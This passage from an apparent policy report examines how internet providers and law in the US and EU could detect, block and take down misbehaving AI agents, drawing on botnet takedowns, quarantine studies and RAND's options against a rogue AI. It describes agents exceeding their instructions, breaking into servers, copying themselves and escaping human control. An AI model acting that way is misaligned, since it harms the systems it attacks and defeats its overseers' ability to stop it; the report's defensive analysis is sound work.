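Network operators disagree about whether an access provider can detect devices taking part in these attacks. In January 2026, small American providers asked for help with Aisuru and Kimwolf on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. The replies contain opinions, often based on long experience, but no measurements.

Mel Beckman (2026), in the thread *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, argued that providers could do nothing at the source without the customer's help. He wrote that the devices get their targets over an encrypted channel and send traffic that looks like ordinary web browsing. In his view, a company has to compare traffic across many networks to see that thousands of ordinary-looking streams are converging on one victim.

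Netscout takes the opposite view. In *ASERT Threat Summary*, Dobbins (2025) writes that Aisuru's devices can't forge their source addresses, so an access provider can trace attack traffic to particular customers and quarantine them. Netscout sells equipment for doing this, which is a reason for caution, but the arithmetic is on its side for the largest floods. If all of Cloudflare's estimated 500,000 devices took part in an attack of 29.7 terabits per second, each sent about 59 megabits per second:

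29,700,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 59,400,000 bits per second

One line sending 59 megabits per second for a few seconds could be uploading a video. But Steven Ferguson, an engineer at an Australian internet provider, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had seen 500 gigabits per second come through Comcast's network alone. At that rate per line, roughly 8,400 lines would be sending to the same victim at once, which would be obvious even in sampled flow records. Dobbins reports that several access providers saw outbound attacks exceed 1.5 terabits per second and that some attacks made parts of large routers fail.

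Beckman is more convincing about quieter uses of the same devices. A small provider with 30 infected customers may see nothing unusual in the requests their devices send to a distant website, and Kimwolf makes those requests harder to spot by imitating Chrome. A television box that relays someone else's browsing is even harder to recognise from the sites it contacts. Some providers do notice the volume of traffic. Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small provider, wrote in the same NANOG discussion about streaming boxes that fill a customer's whole connection and move terabytes a day. Beckman replied that customers are allowed to use all the bandwidth they pay for.

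A misbehaving AI agent usually looks more like a quiet intrusion than a flood. An access provider can notice a flood because thousands of machines do the same thing at once, but a single agent breaking into a company's server produces no such pattern.

Carriers have had more success with command servers than with individual devices. Particle.news' *Lumen Blocks 550+ Kimwolf/Aisuru Command Servers* reports that Lumen had blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers since early October 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Aisuru Botnet Shifts from DDoS to Residential Proxies* (2025) reports that some of the world's largest internet providers also began to share lists of these servers informally. A carrier can block these servers without knowing which customers are infected. But the fact that Lumen blocked so many for two related botnets suggests that the operators quickly replaced the ones they lost.

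### Who pays for outbound filtering

Most access providers defend their own networks well against attacks, because they lose customers when an attack gets through. Filtering the attacks their customers send out mostly benefits others. Robert Coelho, who has spent years defending game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that a company targeted by attacks like Aisuru's needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity to withstand them. The hosting company OVH dropped one protection service as a customer after attacks on the service congested OVH's connections in Miami for weeks.

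Aisuru changed this calculation a little. Its outbound floods were large enough to slow the connections of neighbours who had no infected devices, so providers began to suffer from their own customers' traffic. Charter told KrebsOnSecurity that it monitors attacks in both directions, and Comcast said its network could handle the traffic. Dobbins writes that some operators now suppress outbound attacks, but many don't.

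On the NANOG list, Beckman (2026) told small providers that they were responsible for stopping malicious traffic from leaving their networks, and recommended a paid filtering service. He later conceded that they could not identify such traffic in-house. Ramasubramanian (2026) suggested that they cut off customers identified through reports from outside organisations such as the Shadowserver Foundation, which collects data on infected machines.

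Persuading customers can be the hardest part. Hatton wrote that customers told their television box is infected often reply that they bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or that the provider just wants to sell them cable television. Tim Burke, another participant, had seen owners of these boxes advise each other to switch off their provider's security service when it raised an alert. A provider that keeps trying to persuade a customer may spend more on support calls than it earns from that customer's account that month, and could lose the customer.

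Infections are concentrated on a small number of providers' networks, which makes the problem more manageable. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) used the addresses that sent spam to estimate where infected computers were. About half were on the networks of 50 providers, most of them ordinary, well-known companies. Providers of similar size had very different numbers of infections, so a provider's own policies seem to matter. Aisuru showed a similar concentration. In an attack that Ferguson recorded on 8 October 2025, 11 of the 20 largest sources were American internet providers, and AT&T was the largest.

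A regulator that wanted outbound filtering could therefore start with a few dozen companies. But such a programme may make no measurable difference, as happened with the national clean-up centres in the Conficker study.

### Notifying and quarantining customers

An access provider usually learns about an infected device from the owner of a sinkhole or decoy that the device has contacted. The provider matches the report to a customer and contacts them by email, letter or phone. It usually can't say which device in the household is infected.

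To make sure the customer notices, the provider can put the line in a "walled garden", a restricted network where the household can reach little beyond a page explaining the problem and a few sites for security software and updates. Once the customer has followed the instructions, they can ask for release, often by clicking a button. The provider has to keep emergency calls working if the telephone uses the same line. Encryption makes the explanation page harder to show, because replacing an encrypted website with the provider's own page causes a browser warning.

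*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works in a study of Mirai infections among 220 customers of a Dutch internet provider. Some customers were in an observational study and the rest in a randomised trial. The provider quarantined some, only emailed others, and told a control group nothing. The researchers then used decoys and unused address ranges to see which customers' devices were still trying to infect other machines.

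| Group | Clean within 14 days |
|---|---|
| Quarantined and notified | 92% |
| Notified by email only | No observable difference from the control group |
| Not notified, including customers on two other networks | 58% to 74% |

Quarantine clearly helped, but most of the infections the provider left alone disappeared too. Mirai sits in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. Quarantine cleaned up roughly 18 to 34 more customers in every hundred than doing nothing, but the groups were small, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The failure of email is the more useful finding, because a provider under cost pressure is likely to choose it.

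Only about 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were infected again within five months. This puzzled the researchers, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory were quickly reinfected. The low rate is also hard to reconcile with Dobbins's remark that cleaned devices are hijacked again within minutes. Perhaps many people unplugged the device for good, or made a change that protected it. Aisuru also came years later and exploited different weaknesses.

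Quarantine would stop most agents on a home computer from doing further harm outside the household. An agent that used a hosted model would also lose access to it, unless the internet provider had put that service on its list of permitted sites. If the agent had exceeded its instructions, its owner would probably know what the notice was about, while the owner of a hijacked camera often doesn't. But restarting the computer is less likely to help, because agent programs can be set to start automatically. The internet provider would also need evidence as reliable as a decoy's detection of a Mirai infection, and a traffic classifier with a 1% false-positive rate is far less reliable.

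### Where the comparison with botnets breaks down

Defenders recognise a botnet partly by its code. Every copy of Conficker contained much the same instructions, so antivirus programs could look for them. An AI agent may write new code for each target, but some parts of the agent itself stay the same. The program that runs it is ordinary software, and if the model is on the same machine, its weights are a large file that is often identical to the one its developer published. But thousands of honest users have the same program and file, so finding them shows only that a machine can run an agent, not what the agent has been doing.

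A botnet also needs a way to receive orders, and most of the takedowns in the first table attacked that channel. This part of the comparison depends most on where the model runs. If an agent uses a model provider, its equivalent of a command server belongs to a legitimate company that can cut the agent off without outside help, which puts defenders in a better position than they had with any of the botnets. If the model runs alongside the agent's program, there may be no channel to attack.

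The number of machines involved also affects how easy an agent is to find and what it takes to stop it. A botnet with a million machines leaves traces on thousands of networks, and a court will readily accept that it does harm. One agent on one rented server leaves few traces, but a complaint to the host may be enough to stop it, without an international operation. An agent that copied itself to thousands of machines would become visible in the same way as a botnet, and would probably look like one to the people who found it.

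Attackers have already built a botnet around an AI agent, as ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes. It breaks into servers whose container software is exposed to the internet and spreads to other machines within reach. The established methods should still apply to it, because it has recognisable software and human operators who command it through the messaging app Telegram. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on another botnet, whose sellers advertise that it can steal passwords and use up other people's paid access to AI models. This is only the sellers' claim, but it suggests that criminals consider such access worth attacking.

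For now, botnets would probably help misbehaving agents mainly by providing residential proxies, which hide where an agent's traffic comes from. Taking down a proxy network therefore makes agents easier to trace, even if no agent ran on the hijacked devices. Tom's Hardware reports that one such network, SocksEscort, which sold access through 360,000 hijacked routers and other devices, operated for 16 years before American and European authorities dismantled it.

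### Which takedown methods carry over

| Method | Agent using a model provider | Open-weight model on rented hardware | Model on hijacked or private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Works well, unless the agent has other keys | Works if the host cooperates | No account to close |
| Disconnecting the host (McColo) | Rarely needed | Works on a bulletproof host if its carriers agree | Cuts off the line of a victim or of the agent's owner |
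| Taking domain names (Conficker) | Helps only if the agent takes outside orders | Same, or if its tools find the model by name | Helps only if the agent takes outside orders |
| Substitute server (Coreflood) | The provider already controls the replies | Possible if the model runs apart from the tools | No use if everything is on one machine |
| False peers (GameOver Zeus) | Might disrupt agents that work together | Same | Same |
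| Removal from the device (Emotet, routers) | Seldom worthwhile, since the model can be cut off | The host can delete the machine | Possible with a warrant and a way in |
| Quarantine by the access provider | Cuts the agent off from its model | Doesn't apply in a data centre | Contains the agent, but doesn't stop it running |

A model provider could, in principle, do something similar to Coreflood's substitute server. Instead of just revoking a key, it could return an instruction to end the task and shut down, which the program would carry out like any other reply. This would work even if the agent had a second key in reserve. But it would also mean sending commands to a computer that may belong to a victim, which is why the American government went to court before it told Coreflood to stop.

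On rented hardware, botnet takedown methods work best when the model and the tools run on different machines. A single GPU server that directs a hundred agents is a central controller, so its host can stop all hundred by switching it off. Anyone running such a server has an obvious reason to choose a bulletproof host. Upstream carriers could then disconnect the whole host, as they did with McColo, but they would have to be willing to cut off its other customers too. The expense of GPU servers may help, since a small criminal host can replace a cheap virtual machine far more easily than a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

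Defenders might be able to disrupt agents that work together by feeding them false information, as investigators did to GameOver Zeus. In the July intrusion, agents passed messages through OpenAI's package service, and a defender who controlled that service could have posted false ones. The tactic would be less dependable against agents, because the GameOver Zeus malware accepted any entry in the right format, while a capable model might notice that a message made no sense. Nobody appears to have tried it against agents in a real attack.

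Investigators have the fewest options when an agent runs on hijacked hardware. Emotet's machines accepted the police file because the malware was designed to install whatever its servers sent. An agent without a controller has no reason to include such a feature, so investigators would have to enter each machine under a warrant, as the FBI did with the routers. That only works where they have a way in. The FBI also relied on hundreds of devices having the same malware and the same weakness. If an agent had broken into each machine differently, investigators might have to prepare each removal separately.

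The biggest difference between botnets and AI agents could be how quickly they recover from a takedown. Srizbi's operators needed about two weeks, the makers of GameOver Zeus five weeks and Emotet's ten months. Kimwolf's developers had a countermeasure to the December takedown attempts running by February. Defenders used those gaps to warn victims and update antivirus software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its servers in under 13 hours, so a capable agent that lost one server might find another the same day. Each copy would still need a machine with enough memory to run the model, and such machines are much scarcer than insecure television boxes.

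## The law on inspecting, blocking and slowing traffic

Suppose an access provider notices that one customer's line is probing the remote-login ports of 60 hospitals. Bursts of scanning alternate with uploads to a model provider, a pattern typical of an AI agent. The customer might be a criminal, the owner of an agent that has exceeded its instructions, or a security consultant the hospitals hired. The provider must decide whether to look more closely, whom to tell, and whether to slow the traffic or cut it off.

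American law leaves a provider fairly free to slow or disconnect a customer, but restricts what the provider may read and reveal. The European Union restricts all of these, with an exception for network security. Neither has rules on how network operators should treat AI agents, so a provider's lawyers would have to apply laws written to address wiretaps, spam and pirated music.

### What an American provider may inspect

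The Wiretap Act dates from 1968, and Congress extended it to data in 1986. Its main ban, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes intentionally intercepting a communication a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Intercepting means using a device to acquire a communication's contents, which the Act defines as any information about its substance or meaning. The Act applies whether a person or a program wrote the message, so an agent's traffic has the same protection as its owner's email.

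A provider's staff may intercept communications in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's own "rights or property". A flood that overloads the provider's routers clearly threatens its property, but a scan of 60 hospitals hardly does. The provider could still argue that other networks will block its addresses if it lets the scan continue. American courts have looked for a real connection between the threat and the monitoring, so this exception is a weak basis for reading every customer's traffic in search of agents. The Act's ban on random monitoring, which has an exception for quality checks, applies only to services that carry voices.

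Federal law also allows interception if one party consents, unless it has a criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose. Customers may have agreed to security monitoring in their terms of service, and a hospital could consent to having whatever the scanner sends it intercepted. California and some other states require everyone involved to consent.

Metadata has much less protection. A provider may record that a communication started or finished in order to protect itself, its users, or another provider that helps complete the communication from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive" use. The hospital's own access provider would count as one of those other providers. The Pen Register Act, a companion law on recording addresses and routing information, has similar exceptions. Ordinary flow records of the hospital scan are therefore lawful.

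Traffic fingerprinting is harder to classify because it uses only metadata but may reveal something about what a message means. An inference that a conversation concerns a particular illness comes close to the Wiretap Act's definition of contents, whereas recognising a port scan does not. No American court appears to have ruled on whether such inferences count as contents. The question matters more for research like *Whisper Leak* than for the hospital case, where the flow records alone show the scan.

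### What the provider may tell other people

The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer a communication service to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of messages they are storing (U.S. Code, *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records*, 2023). A similar ban covers remote computing services, a category that includes many cloud products. However, a provider may give contents to the authorities without a court order if it came across them by accident and they appear to relate to a crime, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (U.S. Code, 2010).

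The rules for customer records, such as names and connection logs, are looser. A provider may not volunteer them to a government body unless one of the exceptions reproduced by FindLaw applies, such as the customer's consent or the protection of the provider's own rights or property. But the Act lets the provider give the same records to almost anyone outside government. It could therefore tell a private hospital which customer was scanning it, but a county-run hospital might count as a government body. Cable companies have less freedom, because a separate privacy law generally requires them to get the customer's consent first.

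### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides many of these restrictions for security work. As of 5 December 2026, it was in force but due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a private company monitor its own systems, including data passing through them, for a "cybersecurity purpose", regardless of other laws. This permission covers both contents and metadata. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), the purpose can be to protect any information system, not just the company's own. On its plain wording, the 2015 Act therefore lets an access provider examine the traffic it carries in order to protect a hospital, which the Wiretap Act's exception for protecting the provider's own property doesn't clearly allow.

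Companies may also share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. An indicator is the information needed to identify a threat, such as a command channel or a search for weaknesses in someone's systems, and the hospital scan fits this definition well. Before sharing an indicator, the provider must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The customer's IP address would normally stay in because the hospitals need it to recognise the scan, but they don't need the customer's name.

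Under the 2015 Act, an action that only violates a consumer service's terms doesn't count as a cybersecurity threat. A provider therefore couldn't use the Act to look for agents that merely shop on websites whose owners have forbidden agents to do so.

Blocking has less legal support than monitoring. A company may use defensive measures on its own systems to protect its own rights or property, or on another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent. Blocking traffic on the provider's network purely for the hospitals' benefit doesn't clearly fit either case. A defensive measure also can't involve breaking into or substantially harming somebody else's system, so the provider can't break into the customer's laptop to delete the agent.

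The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that comply with the 2015 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also lists "implementing protective actions" as protected, but the immunity section of the law covers only monitoring and exchanging information. A provider that blocks a customer would therefore be unwise to rely on that immunity. The Act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one.

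Congress has made the law hard to rely on by letting it lapse. It first expired on 30 September 2025. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and a stopgap funding bill later extended the law to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not include one in its version (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

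The dispute is mostly over a provision about speech rather than network monitoring. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on the provision. He objects to past work on disinformation by the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares the initials CISA with the law.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

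EU law protects metadata much more strongly. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to keep both communications and their traffic data confidential. Nobody but the users may tap, store or monitor either without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. A flow record of the hospital scan is therefore itself confidential. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2017 but abandoned it in 2025, so the directive and the national laws implementing it still apply.

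Providers can still do security work. They may process traffic data as needed to carry traffic and bill customers, and the directive requires them to keep their services secure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that an access provider could keep records for seven days of which customer had which IP address, to deal with faults and abuse.

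The nearest European equivalent of the 2015 Act's rules on sharing information is NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity. It covers internet providers, cloud companies and larger hospitals, and requires member states to let them exchange information about threats voluntarily. But it doesn't override privacy law, so a provider still needs a justification under the GDPR and national communications law before it passes on a customer's address.

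| Law | Contents | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act (US) | No interception without consent, a court order or another exception, such as protecting the provider's own network | Provider may record connections to stop abuse |
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Provider may not reveal stored messages, apart from narrow exceptions | Provider may give records to private parties, but needs an exception or a legal demand to give them to government |
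| 2015 Act (US, expires 11 December) | Provider may monitor for security and share what identifies a threat | Same |
| ePrivacy Directive and GDPR (EU) | Confidential without consent or a specific legal basis | Also confidential, but provider may use what it strictly needs for security |

The law can treat a website's name as either addressing information or content. American courts have generally treated a domain name as addressing information, but have accepted that a full web address can reveal content, for example when it includes search terms. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, considers only the packet headers that carry addresses and ports safe to examine for ordinary traffic management. The server name in a TLS handshake comes after those headers, so a European provider that used it to manage traffic would be reading content. Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name,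 so it removes less usable information for a provider that follows BEREC's guidance than for an American one.

### Why American broadband is not a common carrier

Common carriage is the legal duty to carry all customers' traffic without unreasonable discrimination. American telephone companies have had this duty for about a century. Under the Communications Act, internet providers have it only if their service is a "telecommunications service", which simply transmits what the user sends, rather than an "information service", which offers a way to store, retrieve or process information.

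The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband as a common carrier service in 2015, dropped that classification in 2017 and restored it in April 2024, along with net neutrality rules that banned providers from blocking or throttling lawful traffic. On 2 January 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck the 2024 rules down. The Supreme Court had ruled six months earlier that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Communications Act for itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Restoring common carriage would therefore probably require Congress to change the law.

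The ruling made little difference to providers' freedom to act against misbehaving agents. The 2024 rules protected lawful traffic and allowed "reasonable network management", which included security measures. A provider could have blocked the hospital scan while they were in force. Its legal case would have been weaker if it had throttled every AI agent, or slowed one model provider's customers and not another's. Since the ruling, federal law no longer directly bans that kind of discrimination, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a provider that breaks its promises to customers.

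Several states have their own rules. California's 2018 law is the most detailed, and in January 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it. It bans blocking and throttling much as the 2024 federal rules did, with exceptions for reasonable network management and for reasonable efforts to address unlawful activity. Washington State also regulates providers directly, while states such as Oregon and Vermont attach conditions to public contracts. Under California's law, a national provider that wanted to slow all agent traffic would have to exempt its customers in California or defend the policy as reasonable network management.

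### Equal treatment and its security exception in the EU

Article 3(3) of the EU's 2015 Open Internet Regulation requires access providers in all member states to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it and whatever application it belongs to. Providers may manage traffic reasonably, for instance by giving calls priority over downloads when the two have different technical needs, but not for commercial reasons or by monitoring specific content.

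To go further and block, slow or degrade particular traffic, a provider needs one of three reasons:

- to comply with a law or a court order
- to preserve the integrity and security of the network, of services provided over it, or of users' equipment
- to deal with congestion that is exceptional, temporary or about to happen

Even then, the measure must be necessary, and the provider must end it once the need has passed. A temporary block on a connection being used to attack others could satisfy this rule, but a permanent speed limit on AI agents would almost certainly break it.

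BEREC's guidelines, last revised in 2022, support a fairly practical reading of the security exception. They allow providers to block addresses that are the source of an attack, show suspicious behaviour or clearly belong to a botnet. A provider may monitor for threats continuously, but should restrict traffic only when it detects a concrete threat. BEREC also asks national regulators to examine such measures closely, because "security" is a broad term that providers could use as an excuse.

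The hospitals in the scan may be on another company's network, and Article 3(3) doesn't specify whether "users' equipment" includes machines there. BEREC's examples suggest that it does, because blocking the source of an attack usually protects somebody else. If an intruder has hijacked the customer's computer, the provider may also be able to argue that it is protecting that computer, which is users' equipment too.

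The Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act on 21 January 2026. It would merge the Open Internet Regulation with several other telecoms laws. The Commission intends to keep the principle of equal treatment and clarify how the rules apply to new kinds of service. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law, so Article 3(3) remains in force.

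Neither set of neutrality rules covers cloud companies. The FCC's 2024 rules applied to internet access sold to the general public and excluded hosting and data storage. The EU's regulation applies to companies that provide access to the internet, and BEREC treats content delivery networks and hosting companies as users of that access. A hosting provider in Frankfurt may therefore forbid AI agents in its terms of service, although an access provider there may not single them out. The host must still comply with interception, privacy and competition law.

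### Liability for blocking, and for doing nothing

A provider that cuts off an innocent customer might have to pay for the harm. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet services, including access providers, from liability when they act voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material they find objectionable. Courts have applied this protection to spam filters and, in a 2009 case against Kaspersky, to security software that blocked another company's program. In 2019, the appeals court that decided the Kaspersky case refused to apply it to a company accused of blocking a rival's product to gain a competitive advantage.

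A port scan may not be "material" that Section 230 covers. An access provider would probably rely more on its contract, which typically bans attacks on other people's systems and lets the provider suspend service. Keeping the flow records that led to a suspension would help the provider show good faith.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026 reduced the risk of failing to act. Cox is an access provider with about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying an IP address used to share pirated music. Cox warned customers and temporarily suspended them. Its policy allowed it to cut them off permanently after 13 notices, but it cut off only 32. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

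According to the ruling as published by FindLaw, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner has to show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to supply a connection while knowing about the infringement isn't enough. The Court also noted that an access provider can match an IP address to an account but can't tell which person in a household or coffee shop was responsible.

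*Cox* concerns copyright, so it doesn't decide whether a hospital could sue a provider that ignored repeated warnings about an attacking agent, but the hospital would still struggle to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the terrorists' organisation used their services. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wanted to leave room for claims that a provider had aided and abetted infringement, but she agreed that the music companies couldn't prove Cox had meant to help infringers. A hospital would normally have similar trouble proving that a provider meant to help the attacker.

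Cox told the Court that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. That is a litigant's own figure, and customers who stop getting notices may have found another way to share music. The figure still suggests that graduated warnings can work on people who know what they are doing, though they would be less useful to the owner of a hijacked television box.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a company that merely transmits data from liability for it, as long as the company doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the data. The company doesn't lose this protection by investigating in good faith and with care. Hosting providers, however, can become liable for illegal content if they know about it and don't act quickly. A complaint therefore puts more legal pressure on the company that stores an attacker's stolen files than on the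 one that carried them.

EU governments may not impose a general duty on providers to monitor what they carry, although a court can order a provider to stop a particular infringement. In 2011, the EU's highest court ruled against a Belgian order requiring the internet access provider Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. A law that made every access provider inspect traffic for misbehaving agents would face similar objections.

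These European protections concern the data a provider carries, so they don't protect a provider that wrongly disconnects a household. The Digital Services Act requires providers to explain in their terms and conditions how they may restrict the service, and to apply those restrictions proportionately. The customer can also rely on the contract.

### The hospital scan under each system

| Decision | United States | European Union |
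|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Flow records, yes; contents, probably, while the 2015 Act is in force | Packet headers, if strictly necessary for security; contents, only with consent or a specific legal basis |
| Share | Scan details with the hospitals and government under the 2015 Act; the customer's name only in some cases | Scan details, if privacy law allows; the customer's name normally only on a legal demand |
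| Slow | Yes, if the contract allows; state neutrality laws have security exceptions | Yes, if necessary for security and only while the threat lasts |
| Cut off | Yes, if the contract allows | Yes, if no milder measure would work |

In either system, the scan itself is the provider's safest legal reason for acting. Evidence that an AI agent is responsible adds almost nothing, because none of these laws gives a provider extra powers over AI traffic. A classifier's alert alone would be a poor basis for action, because most such alerts would be false and a European provider could hardly describe disconnecting innocent households as necessary. Matching log entries from sixty hospitals would be far more persuasive.

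An American network provider can start with its flow records. It gains little by reading the traffic's contents, since the connection to the model provider is encrypted and the scan consists mostly of empty requests. Under the 2015 Act, it may then send the hospitals the address, times and ports. The hospitals can check whether they hired somebody to run a test, which would settle the matter within hours. The network provider could also send these details to the model provider, which may be able to find the account and read the agent's instructions.

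The law makes it harder for a provider to give the police the customer's name. The 2015 Act covers only information needed to identify the threat, and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger. An agent that has begun shutting down a hospital's systems might meet that test, but a scan probably doesn't. It's also unclear whether a scan is a crime. In 2000, a federal court in Georgia found that a port scan that caused no damage didn't violate the main American computer-crime law. The police can still get the name by serving a legal demand on the provider.

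To slow or stop the scan, the provider could limit new connections from the line, block the remote-login ports, or suspend the service under its contract. The neutrality laws in California and Washington shouldn't prohibit any of these steps. The provider's main legal risk is a mistake that costs the customer money, such as cutting off a consultant during an authorised test.

If the 2015 Act lapses on 11 December, the provider could still keep flow records, warn a private hospital and suspend the customer. It would lose the clear permission to examine the contents of traffic for someone else's benefit, and its immunity from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing. Warning a county hospital would also become legally awkward if the warning included customer records. Congress renewed the law retroactively last time, but a provider that has to decide on 12 December can't count on another retroactive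 renewal.

If the agent gets into a hospital's computer, another American exception lets the hospital authorise government investigators to intercept the intruder's communications with that machine without a wiretap order. The Wiretap Act defines the intruder as a person who has no authorisation. That definition fits if somebody is directing the agent, but it was not written with an intruder that nobody controls in mind, and whether the exception covers one appears untested.

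A European provider should choose the narrowest measure that works. It could block connections from the line to the hospitals' addresses, or to remote-login ports generally, and leave the household's other traffic alone. If the agent switched to other ports or targets, the provider would have a stronger case for suspending the line. It would have to lift the restriction once the customer had fixed the problem. Germany's telecommunications law covers nearly this situation. A provider that learns of disruption coming from a customer's equipment must tell the customer, if it knows who that is, and may restrict the connection until the disruption ends.

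The European provider could warn the hospitals through the national cybersecurity response team, which can pass on the technical details without identifying the customer. This takes longer than emailing 60 security departments, but it reduces the risk of breaching the customer's confidentiality if the activity turns out to be an authorised test.

If the agent runs on a rented server, the neutrality rules do not apply. In both legal systems, the host can block the server's ports or shut it down under its contract with the customer. If the host has checked the customer's identity, it may also know whom to contact.

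### Should operators have wider powers?

Civil-liberties groups object that detecting misbehaving agents requires monitoring everyone's traffic. The metadata collected can reveal personal details, and researchers have used agent traffic to guess people's occupations. Monitoring systems also tend to be used for more than their original purpose. A government that could order providers to look for attacking agents might later ask them to find agents that collect material for journalists or help people get around censorship.

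The 2015 Act raises a more specific concern, because it lets companies give federal agencies information that the agencies might otherwise need a court order to get. The Act requires a company to remove personal information only if the company knows it is unrelated to the threat, so an automated feed can include many innocent people's addresses. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that recent reviews by government inspectors found no personal information shared in violation of the Act.

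Being cut off by mistake is also serious for a household that works, banks and sees a doctor online. A court would normally hear evidence before imposing something similar, but an access provider can do it under a contract that hardly anyone reads. In much of the United States, the customer may have no other fast connection to switch to.

The security case is mainly about speed. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the 2015 Act for ten years. According to Starks, they argued that AI has nearly eliminated the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it, so defenders need to share warnings quickly without worrying about lawsuits. The signatories include telecoms and technology associations whose members benefit from the immunity, but the speed of the Hugging Face intrusion supports their argument.

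The Act's lapse in 2025 provides a partial test. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, found that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of the health sector's information-sharing group noticed that companies were less willing to send threat information to the federal government, and an industry representative said that lawyers had become more involved. This is testimony from interested parties, not measurement, but it suggests that the Congressional Research Service was too pessimistic in saying that the exchange of threat information, and the market for security services, might collapse without the Act. A long renewal still seems worthwhile, especially for hospitals.

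The case for giving access providers more power to read traffic is much weaker. Encryption hides most of the contents, and a legal right to inspect them wouldn't change that. Clarifying the law on blocking would be more useful. American law lets a provider monitor its network to protect a stranger, but doesn't clearly protect a provider that blocks an attack on the stranger's behalf. Congress could add that protection, and the EU could amend Article 3(3) to say explicitly that its security exception covers users of other networks. Lawmakers could limit both changes to attacks that the provider can document, and give the customer prompt notice and a quick appeal.

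Congress could also require some sharing. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for security firms, cloud companies and critical infrastructure, and notes that the 2015 Act doesn't specifically address AI. A duty to share could expose agents that spread their work over several clouds. It might also encourage companies to report every weak signal to avoid a penalty, which would make the useful warnings harder to find. Requiring reports only of confirmed attacks would reduce that risk. Some providers may not report even those voluntarily, since *Cox* has reduced the threat of lawsuits.

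## Emergency orders and large-scale internet shutdowns

Closing an account or blocking an internet connection can't contain an agent that has copied itself to thousands of machines in many countries. The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could switch them off. If they had spread, governments might have considered cutting whole networks off from each other. Some governments have already done this for political reasons.

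### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users didn't intend. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

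One of Vermeer's three options against a rogue AI is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to release AI tools that spread from machine to machine and either use up the rogue AI's computing power or delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative.

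The remaining option is to shut down the internet so that the rogue AI can't copy itself to new machines or coordinate the copies it has. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

The first uses BGP, the routing protocol behind black-holing. If the largest backbone carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all these companies at the same time, and Vermeer expects that most are based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A government could instead try to revoke the digital certificates that some networks use to check routes, but that would affect only the few networks that have adopted a security system called BGPsec.

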